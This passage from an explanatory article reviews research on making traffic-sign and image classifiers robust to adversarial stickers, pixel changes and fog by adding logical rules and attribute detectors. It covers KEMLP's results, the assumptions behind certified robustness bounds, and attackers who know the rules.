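The rules correct the network in the first and third cases. They can't correct it in the second, even though the octagon detector is right, because the octagon rule only requires a stop sign to be octagonal and doesn't require an octagonal sign to be a stop sign. Adding the converse rule, which is also true in Germany, would correct this error.

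Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 12 types of German traffic sign, but used American stop signs for the sticker attack. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary network and of one trained to resist pixel perturbations, each with and without the rules.

| Test | Ordinary, alone | Ordinary, with rules | Pixel-trained, alone | Pixel-trained, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered signs | 99.4% | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
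| Stickers on stop signs | 5.0% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 90.0% |
| Pixel changes of up to 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Adversarial fog | 34.2% | 62.8% | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Ordinary fog | 76.2% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 67.4% |

The improvement against stickers is very large, but the test may have used only about 40 pictures, since every score is a multiple of 2.5%. A network trained against small patches already scored 90% on this test, and the rules raised its score to 100%.

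Most of these figures come from a test that favoured KEMLP. The attacker had full access to the main network but altered the images to fool only that network, not the detectors. Gürel and colleagues also attacked a copy trained to imitate the whole system, and report that KEMLP remained more robust than the networks alone. The fairest test would be an attack with full access to the main network and all the detectors, which is usually stronger than an attack on a copy.

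The results for ordinary fog suggest that the rules help less when one cause affects both the label and the reported attributes. Ordinary fog isn't aimed at the main network, and it also obscures a sign's shape and content. With the ordinary network, the rules improved accuracy by only two points in ordinary fog, compared with 29 points in adversarial fog.

### What the guarantee assumes

Gürel and colleagues prove that enough detectors can make the system almost perfectly accurate. In their simplest case, the main network is always right on unaltered signs and always wrong on attacked ones. There are $n$ detectors for each kind of rule. For a permissive rule, $\alpha$ is the chance that the detector reports the attribute when the label applies, and $\epsilon$ the chance that it does so when the label doesn't apply. For a preventive rule, $\alpha$ is the chance that it reports the attribute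 as absent when the label doesn't apply, and $\epsilon$ the chance that it does so when the label applies. If the two labels are equally common, accuracy over unaltered and attacked signs together is at least

$$1-\exp\big(-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2\big)$$

With $\alpha=0.8$, $\epsilon=0.2$ and five detectors of each kind, accuracy is at least 97%.

This holds only if the detectors make independent errors, given the true sign and whether someone has attacked it. If the five detectors of each kind always fail together, they perform no better than one of each kind, for which the bound is 51%. The simple case also assumes that $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ are the same for attacked signs as for unaltered ones. An attacker who targets the detectors can break both assumptions.

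Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, avoid the independence assumption by bounding the worst case for each detector. They use randomised smoothing with noise added to the pixels, and average each detector's outputs instead of taking a vote. If the smoothed detector gives an attribute probability $p$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a pixel perturbation of length $C$ cannot lower the probability below

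$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-C/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $p=0.9$ and $C=\sigma=0.5$, the probability of "octagonal" cannot fall below 0.61. A second calculation lets every detector's output move anywhere within its own limits at the same time, and bounds how far the final answer can move. The detectors may therefore all fail together, but the guarantee is useful only if each one is hard to change.

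They tested this on PrimateNet, a set of primate pictures with rules about which groups contain or exclude others. In the abstract, they report certified robustness of over 50% with half of the detectors under attack and perturbations of length up to 0.5. An attack on only half of the detectors is hard to picture with a single camera, because every detector receives the same altered image. They also report that the system had higher certified robustness than a single network when all the detectors were attacked.

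The permitted change is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is already a change of length 1.7, so the certificate doesn't cover stickers or new paint. Computing the second bound exactly can take far too long when there are many connected rules. *CARE* (2022) approximates the reasoning with a graph neural network so that the method can handle larger sets of rules.

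### An attacker who knows the rules

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, put the rules into a single network that can give a picture several labels. They turn each rule into a penalty. If $f_{\text{cat}}$ and $f_{\text{animal}}$ are the network's scores between 0 and 1, the penalty for breaking "every cat is an animal" is

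$$f_{\text{cat}}\,(1-f_{\text{animal}})$$

Scores of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.95 for "animal" give a penalty of 0.045. If an attacker makes the classifier score a motorbike 0.9 for "cat" but leaves the score for "animal" at 0.2, the penalty is 0.72.

During training, the penalties push the network to follow the rules on pictures that lack some or all labels. After training, the system adds up the penalties for each new picture and rejects it if the total exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejected about 10% of unaltered validation pictures, which would be too many for a car that has to read every sign. The method needs no examples of attacks, because training enforces the rules only near the training data and an altered picture may fall outside that region.

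Melacci and colleagues found that the rules helped most when the attacker didn't know them. An attacker who knew them could get past the check by searching for a wrong answer that broke no rule, although this took a larger perturbation. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) also studies attacks that respect known relations between labels. Melacci and colleagues leave open how hard it would be for an attacker to work out the rules in practice. For traffic signs it would be easy, since anyone can look up the shape of a stop sign.

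A check on the label has to work even when the attacker knows the rule it uses. It adds protection if changing both the label and the reported attribute requires an alteration that the attacker can't make or that people would notice. A detector that uses only the outline of a sign could meet this condition, because a sticker in the middle leaves the outline intact and the attacker would also have to disguise the edge. An attribute output that shares most of its layers with the label output gives much less reason to expect this, because the attacker may add the attribute to the search and find one small change that produces a wrong label with matching attributes.
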